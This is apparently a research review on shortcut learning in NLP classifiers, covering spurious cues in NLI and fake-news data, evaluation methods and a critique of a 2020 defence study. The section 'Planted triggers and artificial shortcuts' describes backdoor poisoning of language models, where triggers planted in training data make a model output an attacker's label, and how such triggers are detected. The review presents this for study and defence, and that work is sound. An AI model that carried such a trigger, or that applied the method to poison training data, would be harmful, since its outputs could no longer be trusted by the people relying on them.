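These results are best read as evidence of a shortcut. The altered sentences hardly qualify as adversarial perturbations, because "nobody a man is sleeping" is broken English that a reader might take as a denial. The words also worked on a model that was not used to find them, which we would expect if all the models had learned the same correlation. *Unpacking the Resilience of SNLI Contradiction Examples to Attacks* (2024) also reports that further training on data with the triggers spread evenly across the labels made a model more resilient.

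The explanation is less complete for reading comprehension, where the model must find the answer to a question in a passage. Some words in the effective phrases never occurred near answers of the relevant kind in the data, and phrases built from the words most strongly associated with those answers worked only slightly better than inserting the false answer alone.

### Planted triggers and artificial shortcuts

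An attacker with access to the training data can create the correlation. *Mitigating Backdoor Poisoning Attacks through the Lens of Spurious Correlation* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2023) studies attacks in which the attacker adds a trigger (a word, a sentence or a grammatical pattern) to some training examples and gives them all the same label. The trained model behaves normally on clean text but predicts the attacker's label when the trigger appears. The attacker may not need to alter much data. In *Towards Interpreting and Mitigating Shortcut Learning Behavior of NLU Models* (2021), a trigger in 10% of the entailment examples made an NLI model answer "entailment" regardless of the correct label.

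To find planted triggers, He and colleagues used the *z* statistic that Gardner and colleagues apply to ordinary words. A trigger that occurs 10,000 times, always with the same one of two equally common labels, has a *z* of 100, far above the 10.6 for "not" in SNLI. Discarding examples that contained extreme outliers removed every example with planted rare words in four datasets, and almost no clean examples in three of them. The same filter missed a quarter of the altered examples in a news dataset when the trigger was a grammatical pattern.

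A planted trigger can be both a shortcut and an adversarial perturbation. The model has learned a spurious correlation between the trigger and a label, and adding the trigger to a new text can be a small edit that changes the prediction but not the correct label. *From Shortcuts to Triggers* (2023) calls such triggers "deliberately crafted shortcuts" and reports that a method for removing ordinary shortcuts, once adapted, works well against them. However, the usual tests for shortcuts are likely to miss planted triggers because the evaluator doesn't know which feature to vary.

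Similar weaknesses can arise without an attacker. *Securing Code Understanding* (2026) describes "natural backdoors" that models of program code learned from clean but biased data. Removing the trigger token most strongly correlated with the label weakened the trigger much more than removing other tokens did.

People who don't want a company to train on their photographs or posts can also protect them by adding small changes that stop a model from learning much besides those changes. *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) examined several ways of doing this to images. A simple linear classifier trained on the added changes alone matched at least 91.5% of them to the right class, compared with 49.9% for clean images. The changes reveal the label so easily that a network relies on them and ignores the rest of the image.

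*Make Text Unlearnable* (2023) found the same effect with simple patterns added to text. Once a pattern predicts the label almost perfectly, the loss is close to zero and there is nothing left to correct. In one of its experiments the model stopped changing after about 250 training steps. *TextCloak* (2026) gives the objective for such methods, which in the notation used here is

$$\min_{\theta} \; \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \; \min_{x' \in A(x_i)} \ell(\theta; x', y_i)$$

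The inner minimisation finds the change that lowers the loss most, whereas an adversarial perturbation raises the loss. A model trained on the changed text learns an artificial shortcut and fails on ordinary, unmodified text. According to Yu and colleagues, adversarial perturbations also work as artificial shortcuts when added to training images. This is consistent with Ilyas and colleagues' finding that networks can learn from adversarial perturbations.

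### Which features a defence can reach

The constructed classifiers above show that a model can resist small edits while still relying on unintended features. Adversarial training discourages a model from using features that the changes in $A(x)$ can reverse, but it does not directly discourage the use of other features. Jia and colleagues, for example, trained film-review classifiers that were provably correct on about 75% of test reviews under every allowed combination of word swaps, while ordinary training gave 8% accuracy under attack. The proof covers only word swaps, so a model that relied on word count could pass it too.

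Artificial shortcuts in images show the same limit. *One-Pixel Shortcut* (2022) compares faint changes spread across each image with a change to a single pixel. Adversarial training counteracted the faint changes but was less effective against the single-pixel change, presumably because the pixel changed by more than the training allowed for. Hiding random patches of the images worked better against the single-pixel change. Wang, Wang and Yang cite work on images in which robustness to artificial changes brought little or no improvement on natural changes in data. They note that the question had received little study in text.

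The two goals coincide if $A(x)$ includes changes to the unintended feature. A review classifier whose predictions never change when someone swaps the director's name is counterfactually invariant to that name, in Veitch and colleagues' sense. But researchers can build such a set only if they already know which feature to target, and for article length the set would have to include large edits. A lower attack success rate is therefore evidence that a model relies less on a shortcut only if the attack could change the shortcut feature.

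## Evidence that language models rely on shortcuts

A model that relies on a shortcut can get the same score on an ordinary test as one that doesn't, so researchers have to change the input, the test set or the training data to tell them apart. They mostly use one of four methods, shown here for a fake-news classifier that may be relying on text length.

| Method | Fake-news example | What a positive result proves | What it leaves open |
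|---|---|---|---|
| Hide the part of the input that the task needs | Train a classifier on word counts alone | Something other than the intended feature predicts the label | Whether a model that sees the whole article uses it |
| Reverse the correlation in the test data | Test on short real articles and long fake ones | The model fails where the shortcut would fail | Whether some other difference in the new articles caused the errors |
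| Plant a shortcut in the training data | Add "honestly" to the real articles before training | The model can learn a rule of this kind | Whether it learns such rules from natural data |
| Edit one feature | Pad a fake article and see if the prediction changes | The prediction depends on something the edit changed | Whether the edit changed more than the feature |

### Predicting the label without the premise

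Judging whether a hypothesis contradicts a premise requires reading both. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple text classifier on hypotheses alone. It chose the correct one of three labels for about 67% of SNLI and 53% of MNLI, while always choosing the most common label would score about 35% on MNLI. The cues included negation and vague wording. Poliak and colleagues tested hypothesis-only models on ten NLI datasets the same year. According to *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2019), these models scored higher on six of the datasets than always choosing the most common label would.

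These experiments show that the datasets contain cues to the labels, but not that a model trained on complete pairs uses them, because the classifiers were given only the hypothesis. *Stress Test Evaluation of Transformer-based Models in Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (2020) tested models trained on complete pairs by deleting the premises only at test time. BERT scored 35.5% and RoBERTa 35.2%, about the same as always giving the most common label, while one older type of network scored 45.2%. The paper treats the low scores as a good sign. But a model that was never trained on items without a premise may give nearly all of them the same answer, which would also produce a score of about 35%. Such a model could still use the word "not" as a cue when given a complete pair.

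### HANS and other unfamiliar tests

HANS, which McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen published in 2019, targets a different correlation. In MNLI, a hypothesis that reuses the premise's words usually follows from it, so a model could learn to answer "entailment" whenever the words match. One HANS pair has the premise "The doctor was paid by the actor" and the hypothesis "The doctor paid the actor". Every word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise, so the word-matching rule gives "entailment", which is wrong because the actor paid the doctor. The rule would also give "entailment" for the hypothesis "The actor paid the doctor", where that answer is correct.

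Half of the pairs in HANS are entailments, so a model that only matches words gets those right and the rest wrong, scoring 50%. When Ravuru and Srivastava fine-tuned the smaller BERT on MNLI, it scored 52.4% on HANS, although such models score about 84% on MNLI. RoBERTa scored 74.5% on HANS. Random guessing would also score about 50%, so BERT's total doesn't prove that it was matching words. McCoy and colleagues scored the two halves separately and found that BERT got nearly all the entailments right and most of the other pairs wrong, as a model that matches words would. Some of those errors may still come from grammar that is rare in MNLI, as Joshi and colleagues' comparison suggested.

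HANS can detect only the word-matching rules it was designed to test. Many researchers instead test a model on other datasets for the same task, known as out-of-distribution benchmarks, and assume that reliance on shortcuts will lower the score. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, checked this assumption for question answering. They took ten models trained on SQuAD, a dataset of questions to be answered from a passage, and ranked them by accuracy on each of five other datasets. They also ranked them by reliance on five known shortcuts, such as answering a "who" question with the first person named in the passage. They measured reliance as the drop in accuracy from held-out SQuAD questions that a shortcut could solve to those it couldn't.

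The benchmarks varied widely in how closely their rankings of the ten models matched the shortcut ranking. Of the 45 possible pairs of models, TriviaQA ordered only three or four differently from the shortcut ranking, while NaturalQuestions ordered about 20 differently, little better than a random order. SQuAD's own held-out questions ordered about seven differently, which made them a better guide than two of the five benchmarks. The model that came first on both NewsQA and NaturalQuestions lost 4.7% of its accuracy on average when the shortcuts stopped working, compared with 3.6% for the least reliant model.

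One likely reason is that the datasets share shortcuts. Štefánik and colleagues trained more models on the other datasets and tested them for SQuAD's shortcuts. Those trained on TriviaQA and SearchQA lost 15% and 16% of their accuracy, compared with 3% for the model trained on SQuAD. A model can score higher on a benchmark by using a shortcut that the benchmark shares with the training data. The ten models were all older types, such as BERT, RoBERTa and T5. Questions that a shortcut can't solve may also be harder for other reasons.

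### Deleting the nouns

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, tested much newer models on sentence pairs from MNLI and Adversarial NLI (ANLI) with every noun deleted. In an invented example, the premise "The committee approved the budget in March" becomes "The approved the in", and the hypothesis "The committee never approved the budget" becomes "The never approved the". A reader can no longer tell what either sentence is about, but "never" is still a cue for contradiction.

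They tested eight large language models without any training on the task, and compared them with fine-tuned RoBERTa. Seven of the eight answered directly, while Grok 4.7 reasoned before answering. Since the models start from different accuracies, the comparison uses the share of above-chance performance that each one keeps:

$$R = 100 \times \frac{s_{\text{pert}} - c}{s_{\text{clean}} - c}$$

Here $s_{\text{clean}}$ is the score on complete text, $s_{\text{pert}}$ is the score after the deletion, and $c$ is the score from guessing. RoBERTa fell from 87.8% to 72.8% on MNLI, where guessing gives 33.3%, so it kept about 72% of its margin over guessing ($100 \times 39.5/54.5$).

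Damaged text also makes models favour a single answer. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the same label to 87% of the MNLI items without nouns, and it kept only 22% on plain accuracy. Where Talman and Chatzikyriakidis had access to a model's scores for each label, they corrected for this by subtracting the label's average score over all items before picking the highest. This raised DeepSeek's figure to 49%. With the premise removed, the six models they could correct still kept 17% to 39% on MNLI. The 2020 test of BERT without premises did not include this correction.

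The table gives the percentage of above-chance performance that each model kept without nouns. The last two columns are for newly written items.

| Model | MNLI | ANLI | New, MNLI style | New, without cues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa (fine-tuned) | 72 | 24 | – | – |
| OLMo 3 32B | 70 | 19 | 75 | 57 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 68 | 14 | 73 | 54 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 63 | 29 | 72 | 47 |
| GPT-4o | 56 | 26 | 60 | 51 |
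| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49 | 25 | 53 | 49 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 47 | 25 | 54 | 45 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 36 | 23 | 52 | 37 |
| Grok 4.7 (reasoning) | 43 | 38 | 50 | 42 |

Every model that answers directly kept 36% to 72% on MNLI but only 14% to 29% on ANLI, whose writers were trying to fool a model and left fewer easy cues. However, MNLI is old and widely copied, so the large models may have seen its items in pre-training and recognised them even with words missing. In that case, the gap would come from memorisation.

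The pre-training data of the OLMo models are public, so Talman and Chatzikyriakidis could search them for the test items. They found 21% of the MNLI premises and about 72% of those in the first two rounds of ANLI. With nouns removed, ANLI was much harder for the models than MNLI, though it should have been easier if memorised text helped them cope with the missing words. They also compared items whose premises were in the data with those whose premises weren't. Only seven of 80 comparisons showed a reliable difference, with some in each direction, and chance alone would produce about four. They searched the data for the previous version of OLMo and looked only for exact matches, so they would have missed paraphrased copies.

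The stronger test used 368 new items that no model could have seen. For 316 of them, the premise came from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026, and one of two language models that were not under test wrote the hypothesis. Of these hypotheses, 168 were generated with MNLI's instructions and examples, and 148 with instructions to avoid the best-known cues, such as negation in contradictions. The remaining 52 items came from revisions of Wikipedia articles. Fourteen volunteers labelled the items without seeing the intended labels, and the test included only items for which their labels matched the intended ones. Negation words appeared in 39% of the MNLI-style contradictions and in none of those written to avoid cues.

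All eight models kept more of their performance on the MNLI-style items than on the cue-free items. Memorisation can't explain this, because all the items were new. A different deletion, which leaves only nouns and verbs, supports the same conclusion. It removes the cue by turning the invented pair into "committee approved budget March" and "committee approved budget". The seven models tested this way kept 42% to 59% of their performance on MNLI-style items and 62% to 74% on cue-free ones, the reverse of the earlier order.

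The evidence from deleting nouns is less consistent. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis trained a hypothesis-only classifier and separated the items it could solve from those it couldn't. On MNLI, only the two OLMo models and Qwen lost fewer points on the solvable items than on the others when the nouns were deleted. GPT-4o lost 9.2 points more on the solvable items. On the new MNLI-style items, all eight models lost less on the solvable ones, by 11 to 28 points. Nobody has explained why five of the models show this pattern on the new items but not on MNLI. Most of the new items also had only one annotator, and the cue-free hypotheses were longer, which may account for a small gap like DeepSeek's four points.

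Unlike the other models, Grok 4.7 kept nearly as much on ANLI (38%) as on MNLI (43%). This result comes from one reasoning model, tested on 400 items per dataset without the correction for favouring one answer. On the new items, Grok did better where the cues were present, like the others, so it can evidently use them. The result is a reason to test more reasoning models, but it is not yet evidence that reasoning prevents shortcuts.

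When a model is given only "The never approved the", the word "never" is almost the only evidence it has, so "contradiction" is a sensible guess. The same model may ignore the cue when it has the whole sentence. With complete text, the eight models got 93% to 98% of the cue-free items right, so they can draw the inference without a cue. The experiment shows that the models have learned MNLI's cues and can use them, but not how often a cue decides the answer when the sentence pair is intact.

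A model that still performs well after part of its input is deleted is not necessarily using a shortcut. On yes/no questions from BioASQ, a biomedical benchmark, five models kept 64% to 89% of their above-chance performance when the evidence passage was removed, probably because they had already learned the answers.

### Planting a shortcut

An experimenter who plants a shortcut knows what the correlation is and can vary its strength. In *Navigating the Shortcut Maze*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2024) planted seven kinds of shortcut in customer reviews and in short comments labelled with an emotion. The simplest was the word "honestly", which they added to none of the one-star reviews, a quarter of the two-star reviews and so on, up to all of the five-star reviews. In a second test set they reversed these proportions.

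Other shortcuts were less obvious. One was an opening sentence that named either a country or a city. The places differed between training and testing, so memorising the names would not help. Another was the style of the comments, which a language model rewrote to be formal or casual, or to imitate Shakespeare or Hemingway. The table shows how many points of macro F1 three fine-tuned models lost on the emotion task when the test reversed the correlation. Macro F1 runs from 0 to 100 here and gives each emotion equal weight.

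| Planted cue | BERT | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Honestly" | 48 | 32 | 23 |
| "Honestly" or one of 14 synonyms | 34 | 8 | 19 |
| Country or city | 43 | 2 | 1 |
| Formal or casual style | 49 | 36 | 32 |
| Shakespeare or Hemingway | 45 | 31 | 37 |

The larger models barely used the country and city names but relied heavily on style. Their general ability protected them from some shortcuts but not from others that are harder for a person to spot. The rewriting may have changed the correct label of some texts, although that would affect both test sets. These figures are for the strongest version of each correlation, and the gaps mostly shrank when Zhou and colleagues weakened the correlation.

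A planted cue can also change the steps a model takes to reach an answer. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a 7-billion-parameter model that could search the web or run Python code. Half of the 1,000 training questions were factual and benefited from searching, and the other half were mathematical and benefited from code. In each training run, the researchers attached one irrelevant cue, such as a tag resembling a web index number, to all the factual questions. At test time, they attached the same cue to mathematical questions.

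On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the web-index tag raised the search rate from 0.9% to 40.1%. Accuracy hardly changed, at 84.4% without the tag and 83.0% with it, so measuring accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem. Training did not discourage these searches either, because it rewarded correct final answers, and an agent can ignore a useless search and still answer correctly. When Yang and colleagues penalised each tool call that another language model judged unnecessary, the search rate on the tagged problems fell to 0.2%.

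The shortcut did not always form. With another cue, an instruction about how to format the answer, it appeared when 80% of the cued training questions were factual but not when 70% were. Attaching code-like tags to the mathematical questions caused little or no extra use of Python on factual ones. Yang and colleagues think this is because the agent got much better at the factual questions during training but hardly improved at maths, so it had no reliable habit for the cue to trigger. That explanation is based on two tasks and one training run per condition. The tags also had little effect when attached to the factual questions, so whether the cue suggests the tool matters too.

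### Editing one feature at a time

Planted cues show what a model can learn, but a developer usually wants to know which cues in ordinary data a particular model has learned. Ravuru and Srivastava's method, UNMASK, tests for these cues by editing them out one type at a time. A language model first reads unlabelled examples and proposes surface patterns, each written as a short program that returns true or false. The method keeps only the patterns that statistical tests associate with a label in two separate parts of the data. GPT-4o then rewrites examples to remove a pattern without changing the correct label, and another language model checks the result. If the classifier being tested reliably gives the associated label a lower probability after the edit, it was using the pattern.

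This process found ten patterns in MNLI, including word overlap, negation and hypothesis length. BERT used nine of them and RoBERTa six, with the same result in three training runs. Removing any of the three contradiction cues that only BERT used changed RoBERTa's probability by less than three percentage points. Neither model used the tenth pattern, pairing "always" with "never".

Ravuru and Srivastava checked the method on film reviews, where a model is meant to rely on words of praise and blame. If rewriting a review preserves its sentiment, a sound model's prediction should not change. The average change was less than one percentage point for each of the 13 patterns they could test.

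In an audit of 100 edits, the correct label still applied in 94. When a sentence contained several patterns, the rewriting removed them together, so the measured effect is an upper limit on the effect of each pattern. The method also misses any feature that a short program can't detect, which would include much of the style that misled the Llama models.

### Whether newer models outgrow these shortcuts

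Several of these results come from BERT, which dates from 2018, so they may no longer matter. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, repeated the experiments behind 50 widely cited claims about language models on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. They counted a claim as expired if a fifth or less of the original effect remained. By that standard, 44% of the claims had expired, another 34% had weakened, 16% persisted and 6% had grown stronger. Many of the expired claims were about failures of ability, such as miscounting letters or inventing references.

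At least one of the 50 claims Queen and Zou examined concerned a shortcut. It was that language models acting as judges prefer longer answers, even though they are meant to judge quality rather than length. Queen and Zou found that this preference had weakened but not disappeared. Another claim was that these models favour their own output, and that preference had grown stronger.

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested eight models. The only one from OpenAI was GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and none came from Anthropic or Google. In *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, a newsletter post about their work, Turner (2026) criticises sweeping conclusions drawn from GPT-4o in 2026. The results provide little direct evidence about these three companies' current models, but the same pattern appeared on new items in models from seven developers, so it is unlikely to be specific to one developer.

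Stronger models do rely less on some shortcuts. RoBERTa did far better than BERT on HANS, and current models can solve NLI items that contain no obvious cue. But progress on one shortcut doesn't always carry over to others. Ravuru and Srivastava also trained both models to detect toxic comments, using data in which mentions of some demographic groups correlate with toxicity. RoBERTa's worst-group accuracy was 55.7%, slightly below BERT's 59.0%. Size alone didn't help much either. When nouns were removed from MNLI, OLMo 3 32B kept almost the same share of its performance as the 7B version. The tool-using agent learned its shortcut on the task where it had improved most, so a model can get better at a task and still learn shortcuts from it.

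## A 2020 study of three standard defences

Pal and Tople (2020), in *To Transfer or Not to Transfer*, reported that fine-tuning, dropout and adversarial training all fail to stop attacks that exploit unintended features. Their main interest was security. Attackers can freely study a public pre-trained model before attacking a classifier that a company has built on it. The paper covers the three defences in about a page, with measurements for dropout and one form of fine-tuning but only an argument for adversarial training.

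### The classifiers

Pal and Tople used two pre-trained models, GloVe and BERT. GloVe is a list of 400,000 words, each with a vector computed from a large body of text. Unlike BERT, it gives a word the same vector in every context, so "orange" the fruit and "orange" the colour have the same vector. The researchers trained an LSTM, a network that reads a text one word at a time, on top of GloVe, and a simple output layer on top of BERT.

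| Task | Training texts | Classifier | Ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake news | 5,335 | GloVe, frozen vectors | 95.1% |
| | | GloVe, updated vectors | 95.4% |
| | | GloVe, updated vectors and dropout | 95.8% |
| | | BERT | 92.1% |
| Film reviews | 25,000 | GloVe, with or without dropout | 90.3% |
| Newsgroup posts | 11,270 | GloVe, 6 topics | 92.1% |
| | | GloVe, 20 topics | 67.3% |

The news articles come from a collection by George McIntire. *A Benchmark Study of Machine Learning Models for Online Fake News Detection* (Khan, Khondaker and colleagues, 2019) used the same collection and describes its sources. The real articles came from media organisations such as the *New York Times*, Bloomberg and the *Guardian*, and the fake ones from a separate dataset about the 2016 US election. A classifier could therefore score well by recognising how a few large publishers write, without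 checking any claims.

### Swapping words

The attack on the GloVe classifiers starts by giving the classifier single words. A word's "fake" score is the difference between the two probabilities that come back:

$$K_{\text{fake}}(w) = p(\text{fake} \mid w) - p(\text{real} \mid w)$$

If the difference is negative, the word gets a "real" score of the same size instead. "Wikileaks" had a high "fake" score and "Obama" a high "real" score. The attacker scores 1,000 common words this way and trains a small model to estimate the scores of the rest.

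To make a real article look fake, the attacker takes the words with the highest "real" scores and finds the 10 or 20 words nearest to each in GloVe. The attacker then picks the replacement with the highest "fake" score from those with the same part of speech as the original word. In the main tests, the attacker could replace at most 20% of an article's words. Attack success is the share of articles that end up with the wrong label.

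This attack does not measure reliance on shortcuts very well. In one film review it changed "terrible plot" to "unspeakable assassination", and in another it changed the number of laughs from "few" to "several". A review classifier is supposed to use negative words like "terrible", and the second edit arguably changes what the reviewer thought. Pal and Tople do not report having human readers check that the altered texts kept their labels. The film-review results are therefore mostly evidence about adversarial perturbations. The fake-news results are better evidence about shortcuts because a name like "Wikileaks" doesn't make an article false.

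The fake-news success rates could also be different on new articles. Pal and Tople attacked 2,000 articles, but their test set had only 1,000, so at least half must have come from elsewhere, presumably the training data.

### Shortening real articles

BERT resisted the word-swapping attack, so Pal and Tople looked for other unintended features and found length. BERT can read at most 512 tokens. In the training data, 72% of the real articles reached that limit but only 45% of the fake ones did. With equal numbers of each, a rule that labels an article real if it reaches the limit, and fake otherwise, would be right 63.5% of the time:

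$$\frac{0.72 + 0.55}{2} = 0.635$$

That is well short of BERT's 92.1%, so the classifier must have used other features too. To see how much length mattered, Pal and Tople removed sentences from about 100 real and 100 fake articles. Accuracy fell from about 90% to 12% on the real articles and rose to 100% on the fake ones, because the classifier labelled nearly every shortened article fake.

A sample of 100 is large enough to establish a drop of that size, but the result comes from one model and one dataset. The harder problem is that removing sentences also removes content, which may include whatever showed that a real article came from a large publisher.

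*Assessing the Impact of Sequence Length Learning on Classification Tasks* (Baillargeon and Lamontagne, 2022) avoided this problem by leaving the test texts unchanged. The researchers trained RoBERTa on Amazon reviews, keeping only long negative reviews and short positive ones. The model then classified every test review correctly when the pattern held and every one incorrectly when it was reversed. A classifier can therefore rely entirely on length. The effect was much weaker when the classes overlapped in length. With an overlap of 80%, accuracy on the reversed reviews was 77%, compared with 94% after training on the original data. The real and fake articles in the 2020 study also overlapped heavily in length, so missing content may explain part of the fall to 12%.

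Whether longer articles are more likely to be fake or real depends on how people collected the data. Haroon (2026), in *When Benchmarks Mislead*, studied an Urdu collection in which the fake articles were on average 3.4 times as long as the real ones. A model trained on it labelled 99.7% of the articles in a second, balanced collection as fake. Most articles in the second collection were long by the standards of the first, but the two collections probably differed in other ways too.

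Pal and Tople also attacked BERT by adding sentences from a real article to 100 short fake ones. The share BERT recognised as fake fell from 100% to 61%. They attribute this to BERT's internal representation of the fake articles moving closer to its representation of the real one. But the added sentences also made the articles longer, which, according to Pal and Tople's own evidence, makes BERT more likely to predict "real". Adding sentences from another fake article would have separated the two explanations.

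### Fine-tuning

The table shows how often the word-swapping attack succeeded on the fake-news classifiers when it could choose from 20 neighbours and replace up to 20% of the words.

| Classifier | Real to fake | Fake to real |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen word vectors | 75.3% | 54.1% |
| Updated word vectors | 89.3% | 70.5% |
| Updated word vectors and dropout | 75.7% | 78.1% |

Updating the word vectors made the classifier easier to fool, by 14 points in one direction and 16 in the other. Pal and Tople found the same at all five other settings they tried. This happened even though the attacker knew less about the updated classifier. After 1,000 queries, the model that estimates word scores was 89.3% accurate on the remaining words for the frozen classifier but only 62.4% for the updated one.

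Pal and Tople explain that their attack exploits the words the classifier treats as important, which fine-tuning does not remove. This explains why updating the vectors didn't help, but not why it made things worse. A possible reason is that updating lets a word's vector encode the word's correlation with the label. Another of their results fits this. They added up the scores of an article's words and chose the label with the higher total, adjusted for how many words favoured each label. This method labelled 97.4% of 4,000 articles correctly with scores from the updated classifier and 85.8% with scores from the frozen one. Individual words thus seem to have been more informative about the label in the updated classifier. However, the paper gives only one figure per setting and doesn't measure how much the results vary between training runs.

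The evidence on fine-tuning BERT is much weaker, and it varies with the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. Pal and Tople first trained BERT's layers at a rate of 0.000001, so low that they expected its output to stay close to the public version's. The length attack worked on this model, so very light fine-tuning did not prevent reliance on length. As a defence, they retrained BERT at 0.001, and its ordinary accuracy fell from 92% to 70%. They expected the retraining to make the sentence attack harder, but they report no attack on the retrained model, so it is unknown whether that model still relied on length.

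The drop in accuracy probably came from the learning rate. Sun, Qiu and colleagues (2019), in *How to Fine-Tune BERT for Text Classification?*, found that BERT needed a low rate, such as 0.00002, to avoid losing what it had learned in pre-training. At 0.0004 their training failed to converge on a good solution, and the 2020 study used a rate two and a half times higher. Khan and colleagues fine-tuned BERT at 0.00004 on McIntire's articles and reached 96%, although they split the articles into training and test sets differently. Full fine-tuning therefore doesn't have to reduce accuracy on this task. Khan and colleagues did not reverse the link between length and label, so their result doesn't show whether a normally fine-tuned BERT relies on length.

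### Dropout

Pal and Tople tested dropout at a rate of 0.5, both inside and after the LSTM. Attack success rose on only one of the two tasks, although they write that it improved with dropout. On film reviews, it rose from 94.2% to 95.9% for positive reviews and from 95.9% to 97.5% for negative ones. These changes are small enough that another training run might reverse them. On fake news, average success fell from 80% to 76.9%.

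That average combines two larger changes in opposite directions. With dropout, the attack got fewer real articles classified as fake (75.7% instead of 89.3%) but more fake articles classified as real (78.1% instead of 70.5%). A classifier that had stopped relying on single words should have become harder to fool in both directions. The results look more like a general shift towards answering "real", which would make the attack less successful on real articles and more successful on fake ones. The experiment found no sign that dropout made the classifier depend less on single words, but with one training run per condition it can't rule out a modest effect.

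Pal and Tople argue that dropout can't stop their attack because dropout works by preventing overfitting, which the attack does not depend on. They suggest that switching off more units might stop the model from relying on words but lower its accuracy. They tried only one dropout rate, and accuracy on fake news went up slightly. None of the dropout tests involved BERT or length.

### Adversarial training

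The abstract lists adversarial training among the defences that the researchers "observe" to fail, but the paper reports no experiment with it. Pal and Tople argue that training on altered examples reduces a model's reliance only on the words in those examples, so an attacker can pick others. As evidence, they cite *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues, 2018), in which an attack that replaced words in film reviews with near-synonyms fooled a classifier 97% of the time.

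Alzantot and colleagues tried adversarial training in what they call a preliminary experiment. They made 1,000 altered reviews, added them to the 25,000 training reviews, and trained a new model from scratch. The new model correctly classified nearly all of the altered reviews in its training data but was no more robust on the test set. Pal and Tople describe the attack as "100% robust towards adversarial training", which is a stronger claim than this result supports. The only figure near 100% in the original experiment is the new model's accuracy on the altered reviews it was trained on.

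The experiment also used a weak form of the defence. Altered reviews made up less than 4% of the new training set, and the researchers produced all of them in advance by attacking the old model. Standard adversarial training generates new examples throughout, so word swaps that still fool the model keep being added to the training data. The argument that an attacker can always find other words is plausible when the examples are fixed, but it needs testing against standard adversarial training. The experiment and the argument concern only word swaps, so they provide little evidence about a classifier that relies on length.

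### Which claims were still conjectures

Pal and Tople conclude that stopping their attacks requires training methods that prevent a model from using unintended features. They add that such methods "might degrade the accuracy of the model" too much for practical use, but they call this speculation. BERT's fall to 70% does not support it, because they never checked whether the retrained model had stopped using those features. Their claim that building on a pre-trained model makes a classifier more vulnerable is also largely untested. They did not attack a matching classifier trained from scratch, and only compared their attack with success rates from other studies, one of which was slightly higher than theirs.

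The measurements support two narrower claims. A lightly fine-tuned BERT changed its predictions drastically when real articles became shorter, and neither updating the word vectors nor adding dropout reliably protected a GloVe classifier against word swaps. But no experiment in the paper tested whether adding a defence made a model less sensitive to length. The paper left open whether any of the three defences reduces reliance on a shortcut, as opposed to vulnerability to small edits.

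Some of that work suggests that the problem also occurs with other datasets and without fine-tuning. Verma (2026), in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, fine-tuned DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on another widely used fake-news collection. The model beat a simple word-based classifier on ordinary tests, but when the topics changed, its average precision (a measure of how well it ranks fake articles above real ones) fell more than twice as much as the classifier's. *In-Context Learning (and Unlearning) of Length Biases* (2025) reports that language models can learn a link between length and label from examples in a prompt, without any change to their parameters.

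## Why training favours shortcuts, and the effect of dropout

The text of an article rarely settles whether its claims are true, so a fake-news classifier will guess better on data like its training data if it also uses the article's length. In natural language inference (NLI), however, the two sentences determine the label, so a model that compared them correctly would gain nothing from treating "not" as a sign of contradiction. Trained models still do this because training lowers the loss in small steps, and some features lower it in fewer steps than others.

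### How the first feature learned slows the rest

At each step, every training example pushes the parameters towards a better prediction of its label. With two labels and the usual loss, the strength of the push is $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gives to the correct label. The strength is 0.5 when the model is undecided and close to 0 when it is confidently right.

Take 100 articles in which length points to the right label 94 times, and suppose that an intended feature of equal size points to it every time. At the start, the total push towards using the intended feature is $100 \times 0.5 = 50$. Once the model gives a probability of 0.94 to whichever label the length suggests, the push is

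$$94 \times 0.06 + 6 \times 0.94 \approx 11.3$$

The model now learns the intended feature at less than a quarter of the initial speed, although the feature still predicts the label as well as before. Half of the remaining learning signal comes from the six minority examples. If the model memorises those six, that half disappears, and nothing stops the model from growing more confident that length predicts the label.

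*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the name gradient starvation for this effect, in the case where a common feature slows the learning of a rarer one. Pezeshki and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, give a more general definition. Let $s_i$ be the strength of feature $i$ in the training data and $z_j^*$ the trained network's response to feature $j$. Feature $i$ starves feature $j$ if

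$$\frac{d z_j^*}{d(s_i^2)} < 0$$

Pezeshki and colleagues prove that strengthening one feature in the data weakens the network's response to another when the two features differ in strength and partly share the same examples. The proof assumes the network is so wide that it behaves almost like a linear model.

They also trained a network with 500 hidden units to separate two crescent-shaped clouds of points. When no straight line could separate the clouds, the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. When a slight shift of the clouds let a straight line separate them, the network used only the horizontal coordinate.

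They compare this to a chess book in which a red arrow marks the best move in every position. A network can reach zero loss by following the arrows. The positions still contain what it would need to learn chess, but no error is left to drive that learning. They also point out that starvation can be useful, since ignoring weaker features may prevent overfitting if the strongest one also works on new data.

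### When a simpler feature beats a better one

*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly et al., 2020) tested whether simplicity or accuracy determines which features a network uses. It used artificial data in which each example had 50 inputs. One input was simple, with negative values for one class and positive values for the other. The other 49 were complex, with the two classes alternating in five bands. Each input predicted the label perfectly on its own.

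To see which inputs a trained network used, the researchers replaced an input's values with values from other examples. Replacing the simple input's values reduced the network's accuracy to chance, while replacing the values of all 49 complex inputs did not change its accuracy. Networks trained without the simple input reached 100% accuracy, so they could learn the complex ones.

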